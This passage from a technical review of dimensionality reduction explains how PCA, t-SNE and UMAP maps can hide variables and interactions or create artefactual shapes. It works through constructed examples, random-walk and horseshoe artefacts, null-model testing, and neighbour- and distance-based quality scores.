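No comparable guarantees exist for UMAP. *On UMAP's true loss function* does derive the objective that the program optimises, in which sampling reduces the repulsion to a small fraction of its stated strength, as explained earlier. The claim in Verma's slides that there are no theoretical results on UMAP is therefore too strong.

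The exact size of the reduction follows from the sampling. On each pass, the program selects about $W_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$ edges at point $i$, and for each of them it pushes $i$ away from $m$ random points out of $n$. Averaged over both ends of a pair, the repulsion has the weight $(W_i+W_j)\,m/2n$, where the stated objective has $1-w_{ij}$. The similarity at which attraction and repulsion balance is

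$$\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+(W_i+W_j)\,m/2n}.$$

In large data sets the second term of the denominator is tiny, hence the nearly all-or-nothing similarities described earlier. (Strictly, the average step is not the gradient of any function. It becomes one if the program also pushes the random points away from $i$, which made no visible difference in tests.)

On a data set of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the stated repulsion weight averages 0.9999, while the largest effective weight is 0.0043. During much of the run, the stated objective got worse as the effective one improved. Another test reversed the edge weights, so that each point's most distant listed neighbour counted most and its nearest counted least. The map looked about the same, or even slightly better, so the program largely ignores the edge weights.

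The effect is visible even without reducing dimension. The same study took 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring and used UMAP to map them into two dimensions, starting at the correct positions. UMAP contracted the ring until it was almost a thin circle, because it pulls neighbours together until their similarity is nearly 1, whatever their original distance. Minimising UMAP's stated objective would not have preserved the ring either, since its value was about 136,000 for the original ring, 70,000 for the contracted one and 63,000 for a layout in which all points are infinitely far apart. Thin curves on a UMAP map may therefore come from the method. In the worm data, for example, one group of cells looks almost like a line under UMAP but has a clear width under PCA.

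UMAP also has an exact counterpart to the t-SNE impostors. Its edge weights depend on $d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i$, the distance to a neighbour minus the distance to the nearest neighbour. Adding the same constant to every distance, rather than to every squared distance as with t-SNE, does not change this difference or the resulting graph. By UMAP's formulas, strongly and weakly clustered data can therefore have the same weighted neighbour graph, and UMAP lays out the points using only that graph.

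Draganov and Dohn point out that it is not known whether the optimisation reliably converges. They added 10 and then 20 points to a "Swiss roll", a rolled-up sheet, placing them exactly on its surface so that its shape did not change. The UMAP maps changed considerably, while the PCA maps stayed the same.

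## Constructed data: how variables and their interactions drop out of a map

A map can also lose variables, including the ones that matter most to the model. The clearest demonstrations use small constructed data sets, where we know every value and the model's whole rule.

### A product that PCA leaves out

A constructed dataset has four variables, each either −1 or 1, and contains each of their 16 combinations once, so the variables are independent of one another. The model's output is $x_1x_2$, which is 1 if the first two variables have the same sign and −1 if their signs differ. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR).

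| Variable | Values | Variance | Share of total | On the PCA map | Used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ±1 | 1 | 6.7% | no | yes |
| $x_2$ | ±1 | 1 | 6.7% | no | yes |
| $x_3$ | ±3 | 9 | 60% | yes | no |
| $x_4$ | ±2 | 4 | 26.7% | yes | no |

The variables are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the variables themselves. The first two, $x_3$ and $x_4$, together explain 13/15 (87%) of the variance, which most analysts would consider very good.

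The map has four spots, at $(\pm3, \pm2)$, each with four points exactly on top of one another. In every spot, two points have the output 1 and two have −1. A point's position on the map doesn't help predict its output, because everything the model uses is in the 13% that the map leaves out.

Adding a third component may not reveal the rule, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal variance and PCA therefore has no unique third direction. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, notes that eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues can be rotated freely among themselves. If the software happens to return $x_1$, the two outputs remain mixed. If it returns $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, all points with output −1 lie at 0 and all others at $\pm\sqrt2$, so the rule becomes visible.

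No analysis of the two map coordinates can recover the lost information. If two different points are projected to the same position, even a nonlinear model cannot use that position to tell them apart, as *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* (2024) notes.

A pure product is an extreme case, since real interactions usually come with some effect of each variable alone, but models do learn such rules. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) constructed data whose labels depend on the sign of a sum of products. A neural network was right 99.0% of the time, while a model that could only add up separate effects was right 52.8% of the time.

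### What the covariance matrix leaves out

PCA uses only the covariance matrix to choose its axes. Suppose we add the output to the table as a fifth variable, $y = x_1x_2$. Its covariance with $x_1$ is the average of $x_1 \cdot x_1x_2$, which equals the average of $x_2$ and is therefore 0. Its covariances with the other three variables are also 0. Suppose that in a second table $y$ is instead a fair coin toss unrelated to the other variables. Both tables have the same covariance matrix, so PCA gives them the same axes and the same explained variance, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine $y$ only in the first.

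Two variables can have a covariance of zero even when one completely determines the other. Let $x_1$ take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and let $x_2 = x_1^2$. After centring, $x_2$ is 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, and its products with $x_1$ are −4, 1, 0, −1 and 4, which add up to 0. The variables rise together when $x_1$ is positive and move in opposite directions when it is negative, so the two halves cancel. The same happens for any $x_1$ distributed symmetrically around zero.

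This is a dependence in the data, not an interaction in a model. If the map shows both variables, the parabola is easy to see. But PCA ranks them separately by variance, and if the map can show only one, PCA keeps $x_2$, which has a variance of 2.8, compared with 2 for $x_1$. The points with $x_1 = -2$ and $x_1 = 2$ then coincide.

### Variance and relevance

PCA can lose information needed for prediction even when the variables don't interact. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, objected to discarding low-variance components before making predictions. In one of his examples, the height of the cloud base at an airport depends on humidity, and therefore on the difference between the air temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their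 difference varies much less than their sum.

Jolliffe tested this on data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, with sea-surface temperature as a third variable. The last component, approximately the difference between air temperature and dewpoint, accounted for only 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor. A map of the first two components would have explained 99.6% of the variance and omitted that predictor. Jolliffe also cites three published cases, including one from chemical engineering in which a component with 0.06% of the variance was important.

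Something similar happens inside some language models. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions hold 90% of the variance of GPT-2's final activations, and that removing the variation along them did not harm the model's predictions on a sample passage. Quemy also shifted activations a fixed distance along other sets of directions and measured the change in the model's predictions as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence averaged 0.12 for the eight directions of greatest variance and 0.56 for eight random directions.

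The reverse test is to keep the high-variance directions and delete the rest. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept 8 of 768 dimensions in the middle blocks of GPT-2, which held about 95% of the variance. The model's perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Perplexity here measures how badly a language model predicts text and is unrelated to the t-SNE setting of the same name.

The directions of high variance are sometimes also the relevant ones. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, keeping the 32 directions of greatest variance preserved the predictions about as well as keeping 32 directions chosen for their effect on the output. The share of variance along a single concept's direction also differs between tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the direction that separates true from false statements in eight tasks.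 This direction held 29% of the variance in one task and less than 4% in five others, so an ordinary PCA map would probably show it in the first and miss it in most of those five.

### Units and rescaling

Variance depends on units. If we record $x_1$ and $x_2$ in units ten times smaller, their values become ±10 and their variances become 100. PCA now plots these two variables, which account for 200/213, or 94%, of the variance. The map again has four spots, but each contains only one output, and diagonally opposite spots have the same output, so the model's rule is visible.

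A similar reversal affects the weights of linear models. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, draw the same boundary between two classes twice, measuring one variable first in decimetres and then in metres. The variable that looks more important in the first drawing looks less important in the second.

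The usual remedy, rescaling every variable to variance 1, does not bring back the product. In the example, all four eigenvalues become 1, so every plane explains 50% of the variance and the plane the software returns is arbitrary.

Rescaling is not always advisable either. Nguyen and Holmes (2019), in *Ten quick tips for effective dimensionality reduction*, recommend it for variables with different units or very different ranges. They advise against it when all variables share a unit, as in many large-scale biological measurements, because rescaling shrinks variables that carry a strong signal and inflates those that carry none. This advice is sensible, but neither option reflects which variables the model uses.

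Neural networks rescale their own activations, which affects maps of those activations in the same way. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first principal component holds about 93% of the variance in some middle layers of the language model Pythia-160M. It holds 64% after the last layer, but only 6% after the model's final normalisation. PCA maps made just before and just after this step could therefore look very different.

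### How distances merge the variables

t-SNE and UMAP use distances that combine all the variables into one number. In the original example, a change of sign in $x_1$ or $x_2$ adds 4 to the squared distance between two points, a change in $x_4$ adds 16, and a change in $x_3$ adds 36. Each point's two nearest neighbours therefore differ from it only in $x_1$ or only in $x_2$, and both have the opposite output. Even a map that preserved every neighbourhood perfectly would group the points by $x_3$ and $x_4$ and place opposite outputs side by side within each group. If we first rescale the variables to equal variance, each point has four equally near neighbours, two with the same output and two with the opposite one.

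Distances also do not reveal whether variables interact. We can describe the same 16 points by $u = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ instead of $x_1$ and $x_2$. This only rotates the data, so all distances stay the same, and so do the possible t-SNE and UMAP maps. In the new variables, however, the output is

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{u^2}{2} - \frac{v^2}{2},$$

which is one term that depends only on $u$ plus one that depends only on $v$. The model has an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ but none between $u$ and $v$, and the map is the same in both cases.

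UMAP has no equivalent of PCA's loadings, as McInnes and colleagues acknowledge, and they recommend linear methods where interpretability is critical.

UMAP maps can also fail to show large changes in a variable. Draganov and Dohn started with points on a flat sheet in three dimensions. In one version they added a line of points at right angles to the sheet, and in another they added noise to the third variable, with occasional extreme values. The PCA maps changed in both cases, but the UMAP maps stayed much the same.

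The direction in which a variable increases can differ from one part of a t-SNE or UMAP map to another. For example, if many points lie along the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$, a method that preserves neighbours could straighten the curve into a line without misplacing any neighbours. From left to right along this line, $x_1$ rises throughout, while $x_2$ falls until the middle and then rises, so a single arrow for "more $x_2$" would be wrong on half of the map.

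### Colouring the map by a variable

The usual remedy is to colour the dots by the value of one variable. This works well for variables that determine position. On the first PCA map, colouring by $x_3$ gives the two left-hand spots one colour and the two right-hand spots another.

Colouring by $x_1$ gives a mixture of colours in every spot. This correctly shows that $x_1$ is unrelated to position on the map, but a reader may conclude that $x_1$ is also unrelated to the output. Colouring by the output gives the same kind of mixture, as it would if the model's answers were random. Because the points in a spot coincide, only the dot drawn last is visible, so a mixed spot may look like a single colour.

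Colour can reveal an interaction if the map separates the relevant combinations of values. On the map with the changed units, a reader could work out the rule by comparing three copies, one coloured by $x_1$, one by $x_2$ and one by the output. But the reader would need to know which two variables to compare, and 100 variables form 4,950 pairs.

Small differences can also disappear in the colour scale. Rainer, Mayr and colleagues (2022), in *Opening the black-box of Neighbor Embedding with Hotelling's T² statistic and Q-residuals*, coloured a UMAP map by a variable called Y8 and saw no clear difference between two clusters. A separate calculation of each variable's contribution showed that Y8 was the main difference between them. The gap between the clusters was small compared with Y8's full range, which the colours had to cover.

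### Misreading loadings, arrows and axes

People can easily mistake a variable's loading for its importance to the model. In the product example, the model uses only $x_1$ and $x_2$, yet their loadings are zero on both axes. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so two programs may return mirror images of the same map.

Many PCA maps are biplots, which also show each variable as an arrow from the origin to the point given by its two loadings, often with the $\sqrt\lambda$ scaling mentioned earlier. *Mapping the global election landscape on social media in 2024* states a common rule for reading biplots, that the cosine of the angle between two arrows equals the correlation between the variables. But *A biplot correlation range for group-wise metabolite selection in mass spectrometry* explains that a biplot shows a low-dimensional approximation of the data. The rule is exact only if this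 approximation leaves out nothing about the two variables.

The rule fails in the earlier example with variables A, B and C. A and B have the same loadings, so their arrows coincide and the rule gives a correlation of 1, but the true correlation is 0.8.

The error can be much larger, even on a map that explains nearly all the variance. Let $z$, $e$ and $w$ be independent with variance 1, and suppose we measure $z+e$, $z-e$, $10z$ and $10w$. The first two measurements are uncorrelated, because the contributions of $z$ and $e$ to their covariance cancel. The eigenvalues are 102, 100, 2 and 0, so the map explains 99% of the variance and leaves out only $e$. On the biplot, the arrows for $z+e$ and $z-e$ coincide, as if their correlation were 1. With the $\sqrt\lambda$ scaling, the one clue is that each of these arrows has length 1 while its variable has a standard deviation of 1.41, which means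 the map contains only half of that variable's variance.

Even a correct angle would describe only a correlation in the data, not an interaction in the model.

The proportions of a plot can also affect which clusters readers see. Nguyen and Holmes drew a PCA map of two simulated Gaussian clusters. In a square plot, the points appeared to form a top group and a bottom group that did not match the real clusters. The correct grouping appeared once a unit had the same length on both axes. They note that square plots are the convention for t-SNE, whose axes are unordered and equally weighted.

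### When the interaction does show

An interaction can appear on a map of inputs if the variables involved account for most of the distances, as they do after the change of units. It can also affect maps of activations and attribution scores. A network that has learned the rule must compute something equivalent to the product, and that quantity may have its own direction in a later layer, although no single direction in the inputs corresponds to it. Its visibility on a map of that layer depends on how much of the layer's variance it accounts for.

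Few published experiments test this directly on constructed data. The clearest is by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks with 32 binary inputs on two tasks. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard one was to report whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd. This property is called parity, and it extends XOR to four variables. The networks learned to do both tasks perfectly on new data.

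A PCA map of the activations just before the output showed two clean clusters matching the easy property and almost no sign of parity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and parity for about 5%. When the researchers kept only the first two components of a network's activations, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on parity.

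Yet the missing direction was the one the network used for parity. Shifting the activations along it reversed the network's answers on parity but didn't change its answers to the easy question unless the shift was extremely large.

Parity was visible on the third component. Each further easy question the researchers added to the training moved it one component later, so that with four it appeared on the sixth. The t-SNE maps did better with only a few easy questions, showing parity clearly, but with four a reader would have struggled to notice it without labels. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in realistic models, which may compute hundreds of such properties, the simpler ones would obscure some of the complex but important ones in any typical plot.

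The simpler property does not always dominate. Teaching a network parity first narrowed the gap, and some training methods combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reversed it slightly. In one experiment with images, a ResNet, a type of neural network, gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although shape was harder to learn. We therefore cannot infer how complex a property is from whether it appears on a map.

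Two other studies indirectly support UMAP. *Visualization of Emergency Department Clinical Data for Interpretable Patient Phenotyping* (2019) used synthetic records with known groups that differed in many dimensions. Clusters found on a two-dimensional PCA map matched the true groups at close to chance level, whereas the UMAP map kept most members of a group together. The test covered groups but not interactions.

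The second study, *DimVis* (Salmanian, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), used real data from 699 breast tumour samples with nine variables each. The researchers trained a separate model to distinguish one UMAP cluster from the rest of the samples. The most useful information was a pair of variables, uniformity of cell size and a measure of chromatin texture. Samples tended to belong to the cluster if one of the two was low and the other high, which is the XOR pattern. UMAP had grouped these samples together, but the separate model was needed to identify the two variables.

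## Constructed data: shapes that come from the method

A map can also contain shapes that do not correspond to anything in the process that generated the data. Researchers can be certain of this when they generated the data themselves, for instance from random numbers.

### Smooth curves from random walks

A random walk repeatedly takes a step in a random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated 1,000 steps of such a walk in 10,000 dimensions and applied PCA to the positions. The first two components gave a smooth parabola, even though each step was random. Other pairs of components gave other Lissajous curves, which are made by plotting one cosine wave against another.

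This happens because two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. If every step has length 1, the squared distance between the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is almost exactly $|t-s|$, by Pythagoras' theorem. Chance therefore hardly affects the distances. PCA of centred data depends only on these distances, apart from rotations and reflections, so nearly every walk gives the same map.

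To find out what that map looks like, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wrote each position as a sum of steps. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the problem reduces to a matrix with 2 on its diagonal and −1 on either side of it. Applied to a cosine wave, this matrix returns the same wave multiplied by a constant:

$$2\cos\theta t-\cos\theta(t-1)-\cos\theta(t+1)=2(1-\cos\theta)\cos\theta t,\qquad \theta=\frac{\pi k}{n}.$$

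The variance along component $k$ is proportional to the inverse of that constant, which is about $n^2/(\pi^2k^2)$. On the same scale the total variance is $(n^2-1)/6$, so component $k$ holds a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

(The printed derivation divides by the total before centring, $n(n+1)/2$, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The centred total gives the result directly.)

The first four principal components of a pure random walk explain 61%, 15%, 7% and 4% of its variance. A two-dimensional map therefore explains 76%, compared with 49.1% for the mouse brain cells mentioned earlier. The position at step $t$ along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta-1$, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, so the points lie on a parabola.

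The result does not depend on the exact distribution of the steps, as long as they have a mean of zero and spread over many more directions than there are steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, also makes no difference if the walk is long enough.

### Plots of a network's training path

Researchers plot the training of a neural network in the same way, with each dot standing for all the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at one moment. Earlier studies found that the first two components captured most of the variance in such paths. The same is true of a random walk, which also traces a parabola when plotted on those components. These properties alone therefore don't show that training follows a simple route, or that it has two phases with a turning point between them.

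Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein directly compared neural network training with a random walk. They trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps and recorded 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end. PCA on 25 million variables was not feasible, so they first randomly projected the parameters into 30,000 dimensions. In the middle of training, the curves strongly resembled those of a random walk. However, the first component held more variance than it would in a random walk, especially at the end. They interpret this excess as drift, meaning that the network kept moving in a consistent direction over long stretches. Because a random walk also produces the parabola, only the excess is informative about this network's training.

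The same caution applies to a token's activation as it passes through a language model, because each block typically adds its output to the activation it receives. If these additions were unrelated and similar in size, the path would be a random walk of a few dozen steps in thousands of dimensions, and PCA would again give a parabola.

### Horseshoes

Statisticians have for decades called a similar curve the horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied it in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They measured the distance $d$ between two members as the share of votes on which the two disagreed, then replaced $d$ with $1-e^{-d}$, which is close to $d$ for similar members but levels off for dissimilar ones. They then used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table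 of distances into positions, and got a three-dimensional map with two horseshoes, one for each party.

To explain the shape, they constructed a simpler case in which politicians stand at equal intervals on a line from left to right. Scaling the true distances would reproduce the straight line. With the levelled-off distances, the first coordinate is approximately $\sin(3.67(x-\tfrac12))$ and the second $\cos(6.39(x-\tfrac12))$, where $x$ runs from 0 to 1 along the line. Plotting the two coordinates against each other produces a horseshoe, although the politicians differ only in their position on the line.

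PCA applied directly to the votes gives a similar picture, and its link with random walks is exact if each bill divides the line at a random point, with everyone to the left voting one way and everyone to the right the other. Each disagreement adds the same amount to the squared distance between two members, so the squared distance is proportional to the gap between them on the line, just as it is proportional to the number of steps in a random walk. For three members at equal intervals, the squared distances are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2, so the three form a right-angled triangle rather than a straight line.

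The bend is therefore a real property of the table of votes, but it would be a mistake to treat the second axis as a second political dimension. The order along the curve does carry information, and it mostly agreed with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, an advocacy group that scores members on 20 selected votes. In one exception, two Republicans both had a rating of 15% but were far apart on the curve, at ranks 248 and 373. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same bill.

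Ecologists often see horseshoes too. In a survey of ecological factors across Belgium, the curve closely followed altitude. Standard methods can remove the bend, but no PCA setting does. An analyst who reads only the order of points along the curve does not need to remove it.

### Waves from smooth and shifted signals

PCA can produce waves from data that change smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the data oscillates. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) describe how Shinn obtained these phantom oscillations from smooth signals and from signals shifted in time relative to one another.

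The effect of shifts is easy to derive. Suppose many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ responds with strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Its response is then approximately

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i z(t)+a_i\tau_i z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, PCA would describe all the neurons with one component. The shifts add a second component that resembles the slope $z'(t)$, which rises above zero and then falls below it like one cycle of a wave. The next term of the expansion adds a third component with one more swing. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives this derivation because its analysis of a memory task had produced such components, probably as artefacts of combining neurons from different recording sessions, in which the timing of responses varied.

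The components can be smooth waves even when the original signal is jagged. Konstantin (2012) generated 50 random numbers, repeated each five times to make a jagged sequence of 250 values, and produced 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount with the end wrapping round to the start. The leading components were sine and cosine waves. Random shifts make the covariance between two positions depend only on how far apart they are, and the eigenvectors of any such covariance matrix are waves. The original sequence affects only how much variance each wave accounts for.

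Aligning the signals before applying PCA removes the waves caused by shifts, but not those caused by smoothness. A more flexible method may not help, since Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a variant designed to find rotations in neural activity, finds them even where none exist.

### Perplexity and clusters in noise

Distill's 2016 interactive article *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* contains the best-known experiments on t-SNE. It applies t-SNE to small constructed data sets at perplexities from 2 to 100, usually for 5,000 steps. The table lists four cases in which the setting changes what a reader would conclude.

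| Constructed data | Map at one perplexity | Map at another |
|---|---|---|
| 500 points of Gaussian noise with 100 variables | distinct clumps (2) | an even cloud (30) |
| Three Gaussian clusters of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another | equal gaps (below 50) | a good impression of the true gaps (50) |
| A trefoil knot in three dimensions, five runs | two closed loops and three broken curves (2) | five matching maps (50) |
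| A group of 75 points inside another group 50 times as wide, with 50 variables | one group inside the other (30) | the outer group as a thin ring (50) |

The clumps in noise form because, at perplexity 2, each point divides its affinity among about two others. With so few neighbours, points link into small groups by chance. Little attraction holds these groups to one another, so the repulsion between all points pushes the groups apart. At perplexity 30 the clumps are gone. Coenen and Pearce warn in *Understanding UMAP* that UMAP can also produce false clusters in noise when the number of neighbours $k$ is small.

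In a Gaussian cloud with 100 variables, most points lie at nearly the same distance from the centre and are spaced roughly evenly. The even cloud at perplexity 30 is therefore more accurate than any linear projection, according to Distill, though it may surprise readers who expect a Gaussian cloud to be dense in the middle.

In the second case, a perplexity of 50 works only because of the size of the clusters. Each point has 49 others in its own cluster, so at a perplexity of 50 it must give some affinity to points elsewhere, and the nearer cluster receives more of it. When the clusters were enlarged to 200 points each in the Distill article, none of the perplexities tried gave a good result, because even a perplexity of 100 can be reached within a single cluster. Real data usually contain clusters of different sizes, so one perplexity may not suit them all.

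A higher perplexity can also introduce an error. The outer group in the last case is an ordinary Gaussian cloud whose points are all about equally far from the inner group, but the plot shows it as a ring, which looks like a one-dimensional structure. UMAP could not separate nested groups in Coenen and Pearce's tests, especially with many variables.

Stopping too early is another avoidable cause of strange shapes. Distill's maps of two ordinary clusters squeezed them into lines or almost into points after 10 to 120 steps, but these shapes disappeared once the layout stabilised.

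### Distortions that remain at every setting

Better settings do not restore differences in cluster size. In a Distill example, t-SNE gave two Gaussian clusters in the plane about the same size, although one was originally ten times as wide as the other. The cause is the widths $\sigma_i$, which grow in proportion to the distances, as noted earlier. It cannot be a lack of room, because the data were already two-dimensional. If one cluster is an enlarged copy of another and the two are far apart, the affinities inside them are identical, so the difference in size is lost before the layout begins. Coenen and Pearce call relative cluster size on a UMAP map essentially meaningless because UMAP also uses local distances.

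The same adjustment bends straight lines. A Distill example has two parallel rows of 75 points in the plane, with a little noise. Even at the perplexities that worked best, t-SNE curved both rows slightly outwards, because it enlarges dense regions and the middle of a row is more crowded than its ends.

### Starting positions

Coenen and Pearce also compared t-SNE and UMAP on a 50,000-point 3D scan of a woolly mammoth's skeleton. t-SNE began to show the overall shape only at a perplexity of about 1,000, and its maps varied widely from run to run. UMAP kept more of the shape and produced very similar maps each time. Coenen and Pearce attribute this to UMAP's greater emphasis on global structure.

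Differences between UMAP and t-SNE plots may come from the starting positions rather than the methods themselves. UMAP normally starts from a layout computed from its neighbour graph, while t-SNE has traditionally started from random positions. Kobak and Linderman argued this in 2021, showing that the two methods preserved global structure about equally well when given an informative start, and that both did poorly with a random one.

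The starting position matters most when clusters are well separated. Points in different clusters then have almost no affinity for one another, so only repulsion acts between the clusters, and many arrangements of them score nearly the same. The program tends to keep whichever arrangement the starting position produced.

Starting t-SNE from a PCA map therefore removes much of the variation between runs and usually gives a more sensible arrangement. But the arrangement comes largely from PCA, so two clusters that PCA wrongly places side by side may stay there, and repeating the run from the same start would reproduce the error. A good start also does not correct cluster sizes, and it did not prevent UMAP from shrinking the flat ring described earlier.

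### Comparing a map with a null model

An analyst can use the simulated walks and noise clouds as null models, which are data without the structure in question, and plot them in the same way as the real data. Comparing a particular map with a null model takes four steps.

1. Choose a number that measures the supposed structure, such as the variance explained by the first component or the silhouette score of the clusters.
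2. Generate many data sets that lack the structure but match the real data in other respects.
3. Treat each of them exactly like the real data. If the analyst tried six perplexities and kept the most striking map, the same selection has to be made for every null data set.
4. Count how often the number is at least as large in the null data as in the real data.

Null data are commonly generated by shuffling the values of each variable separately, which removes any relationship between variables. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* uses a permutation test with 10,000 repetitions to judge whether three input settings of a simulated neuronal network varied together. Shuffling suits these data because each row is a separate combination of settings and the rows have no natural order.

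Shuffling each coordinate separately would be the wrong test for a training path. Shuffling the walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions this way spreads its variance over 999 components, the largest of which holds far less than 1%. The first component of the unshuffled walk holds 61%, which looks overwhelmingly significant in comparison, although the walk is random. The test correctly detects that successive positions are related, but this is true of every path. A claim about the route that training takes needs a random walk as its null model, preferably with the same step sizes as the training path.

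Climate researchers faced the same problem when looking for cycles in temperature records and similar series. Smith notes in *Monte Carlo SSA* that the available tests could distinguish an oscillation only from white noise, in which successive values are unrelated. The article introduces a test against coloured noise, in which successive values may be correlated.

Enderle applied similar reasoning to a study that had reported a few basic "plot arcs" in fiction, which are wave-like curves of positive and negative sentiment over the course of a story. A decomposition closely related to PCA produces such waves from random-walk noise. Almost all the reported arcs were also consistent with heavily smoothed white noise, so the curves alone are not convincing evidence that stories follow a few basic patterns. Enderle does not conclude that sentiment in fiction is random.

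Data can match a null model and still have structure. ResNet-50-v2 produced curves much like those of a random walk, yet it learned to classify 71.46% of the validation images correctly. Comparing data with a null model tests only the properties that the chosen number or picture captures, and learning may affect others.

The data may also cover too short a period. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated random walks with a pull towards a centre, a simple model of training near a minimum. Before each random step, the walk moved back towards the centre by a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance from it. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the pull begins to matter only after about 5,000 steps, and the curves for the first 1,000 steps were almost identical to those of a walk without the pull. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the curves no longer resembled those of a walk without the pull.

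In another experiment, they trained a linear model on constructed data whose correct solution was a fixed list of 10,000 numbers. The model's steps became exponentially smaller as training went on. They then simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. Its PCA curves looked very similar to those of the training path, even though only the model was approaching a definite solution.

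## How distortion is scored, and what audits of real data found

Researchers can check a map of synthetic data against the structure they built into the data. They usually don't know the true structure of real data, so they compare the map with the original high-dimensional points and calculate a quality score, or quality metric, that measures how well the two agree. Many such scores exist, and two of them can rank the same maps in opposite orders.

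### Comparing neighbours

The simplest score is neighbour overlap. For each point $i$, let $N_k(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in the data and $M_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest on the map. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

$$Q_k=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\big|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)\big|.$$

Even a random map gets some neighbours right. Its expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$, which approaches 1 as the neighbourhood grows to include nearly all the data. A corrected version, $R_{NX}$, subtracts this chance level and rescales the rest, so that a random map scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1:

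$$R_{NX}(k)=\frac{(n-1)\,Q_k-k}{n-1-k}.$$

Both scores count a near miss and a gross error alike. Trustworthiness and continuity take the size of the error into account. Let $r_i(j)$ be the rank of point $j$ when the other points are sorted by their distance from $i$ in the data, and $s_i(j)$ its rank on the map. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives formulas equivalent to

$$\text{trustworthiness}=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\;\sum_{j\in M_k(i)\setminus N_k(i)}\big(r_i(j)-k\big),$$

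$$\text{continuity}=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\;\sum_{j\in N_k(i)\setminus M_k(i)}\big(s_i(j)-k\big).$$

Trustworthiness falls with every false neighbour (a point that is close on the map but not in the data), and it falls more the farther away that point is in the data. Continuity penalises missing neighbours (points that are close in the data but not on the map) in the same way, using how far away they are on the map. When $k$ is less than half of $n$, the normalising factor gives the worst possible map a score of 0.

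For example, take eight points equally spaced around a circle, numbered 0 to 7 in order. Cut the circle between 7 and 0, lay it out along a line, and set $k=2$. Points 1 to 6 keep both neighbours. Point 0 loses neighbour 7 and gains 2, while point 7 loses 0 and gains 5. In total, 14 of the 16 neighbours are kept, so the overlap is 0.875 and $R_{NX}$ is $(7\times0.875-2)/5=0.825$.

The two false neighbours are small errors. Points 2 and 6 are equally far from point 0 on the circle, and if we break this tie in the map's favour, point 2 has rank 3, one place beyond the cutoff of 2. The same is true at the other end of the line. With a factor of 1/72, trustworthiness is $1-2/72=0.972$. The two missing neighbours are larger errors because points 0 and 7 are at opposite ends of the line. Each has rank 7 from the other, five places beyond the cutoff, so continuity is $1-10/72=0.861$.

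Trustworthiness is higher than continuity here because the map tore the data apart. Continuity is higher if we instead flatten the circle onto a diameter chosen so that the eight points land on four positions, because points from opposite sides of the circle then coincide.

| Score at $k=2$ | Circle cut open | Circle squashed flat |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| $R_{NX}$ | 0.825 | 0.650 |
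| Trustworthiness | 0.972 | 0.833 |
| Continuity | 0.861 | 0.889 |

PCA can place distant points close together, but it cannot move nearby points farther apart, because a projection never lengthens a distance. Reporting both trustworthiness and continuity helps a reader tell which kind of error dominates.

None of these numbers measures whether a loop has become a line. With 1,000 points on the circle instead of eight, the same cut would leave an overlap of 99.9%. *An evaluation framework for dimensionality reduction through sectional curvature* (2023) makes this objection with a sheet that crosses itself on the map, where most points keep their neighbours but the overall shape is lost. The score also depends on the choice of $k$.

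### Comparing distances

Other scores use the distances between all pairs of points. The Shepard goodness score is the rank correlation between the pairs' distances in the data and their distances on the map. It is 1 if both sets of distances put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the circle, it is 0.64 after cutting and 0.53 after squashing.

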